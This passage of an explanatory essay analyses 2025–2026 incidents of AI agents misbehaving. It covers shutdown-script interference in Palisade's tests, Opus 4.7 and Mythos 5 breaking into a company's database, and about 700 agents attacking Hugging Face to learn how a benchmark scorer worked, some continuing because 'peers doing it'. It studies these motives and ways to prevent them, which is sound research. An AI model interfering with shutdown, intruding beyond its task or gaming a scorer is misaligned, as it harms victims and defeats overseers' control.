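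### An apparent wish to survive

Changing an agent's instructions can also reveal that observers have attributed the wrong motive to it. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some models working through a series of maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut their computer down. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested whether unclear instructions could explain the agent's interference with its shutdown. The original instructions told the agent to finish the problems and also mentioned the shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority. An agent trying only to finish its task might therefore treat the shutdown as an obstacle. When they added a clear statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped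 interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

This is strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive, since a sentence about priorities would not remove such a drive. It doesn't rule out a weak preference that clear instructions override. To test for that, one could keep the original ambiguity and have the script end the task but leave the agent running. If agents interfered just as often, a preference for their own survival would not explain the interference.

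Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 follows the same logic. A clear prohibition stopped that attack, which suggests the model misunderstood what it was permitted to do rather than wanting to attack. Neither result excuses the original behaviour, since someone unsure whether they may break into a company's database can ask first.

### What did the Hugging Face agents want?

Nobody could run such an experiment on most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model behind them. Wijk and colleagues had to infer the motive from transcripts, and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

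The figures come from the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. AI agents labelled the motives in each transcript, using as many labels as seemed to apply. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, so at least 86 transcripts had both labels. Other labels included a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure (66) and a wish to help other agents (21).

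To produce the ranking, an AI agent then picked one primary motive for each transcript. It chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart because an agent could want to read earlier runs for either reason. If a quarter of the 60 agents labelled as interested in the scorer actually wanted solutions, the two groups would be about the same size. The 100 agents were also not a random sample of the 700, and those that started the attack may have had different reasons from those that joined later.

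The agents' situation is better evidence than the percentages. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. An agent in this position would gain much more from details about the scorer than from an answer key. OpenAI used no such check, but an agent's motives depend on what it believes. A leading agent also seems to have lost interest in the attack after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the benchmark. The conclusion seems likely to be right for the group, but applying it to any one agent would be risky, because many had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

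There is less doubt about what the agents knew. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few acted on their concerns. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering.

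Whichever motive came first, the break-in was a means to an end, so the harm was goal-directed. The motive matters more for prevention, because better protection of the answers would help if the agents wanted answers, but removing the impossible tasks would make more sense if they wanted to satisfy a scorer on those tasks.

### Chimpanzees and anecdotes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading motives into this kind of material. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers at the time reported remarkable conversations with apes that had learned signs. Later analysis suggested that the apes were often imitating or responding to cues from their trainers, and that the researchers had picked out the most impressive moments.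 Summerfield and colleagues argue that the AI research similarly relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and loosely applies words such as "pretend" that assume the motive in question.

Parts of the 2026 investigations are open to this criticism. Mythos 5's remark that something "smells like the REAL internet" is vivid, but it is one of only three such cases in a run of almost 1,900 actions. The researchers mostly saw quotations from the Hugging Face agents that other AI agents had selected. The term "biased reasoning" also sounds like a motive.

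The edited replays are much less open to the criticism. They compare the same agent in the same situation with one thing changed, and they could have given the opposite result. If evidence that the situation was real had made Mythos 5 stop, the July verdict would have looked right. The self-preservation test had the same strengths, and its result counted against self-preservation, the more exciting explanation.

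A common reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that harmful conduct matters whatever the motive behind it. This is true for the victims, since the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agent was scheming, careless or mistaken. It is also true for containment, because a sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents without anyone knowing the models' intent.

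The reply is less useful for repairing the model. A clear prohibition would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 often ignored a similar reminder after three turns, so better instructions alone would not be enough. Anthropic had excluded some environments that teach models to accept failure from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.
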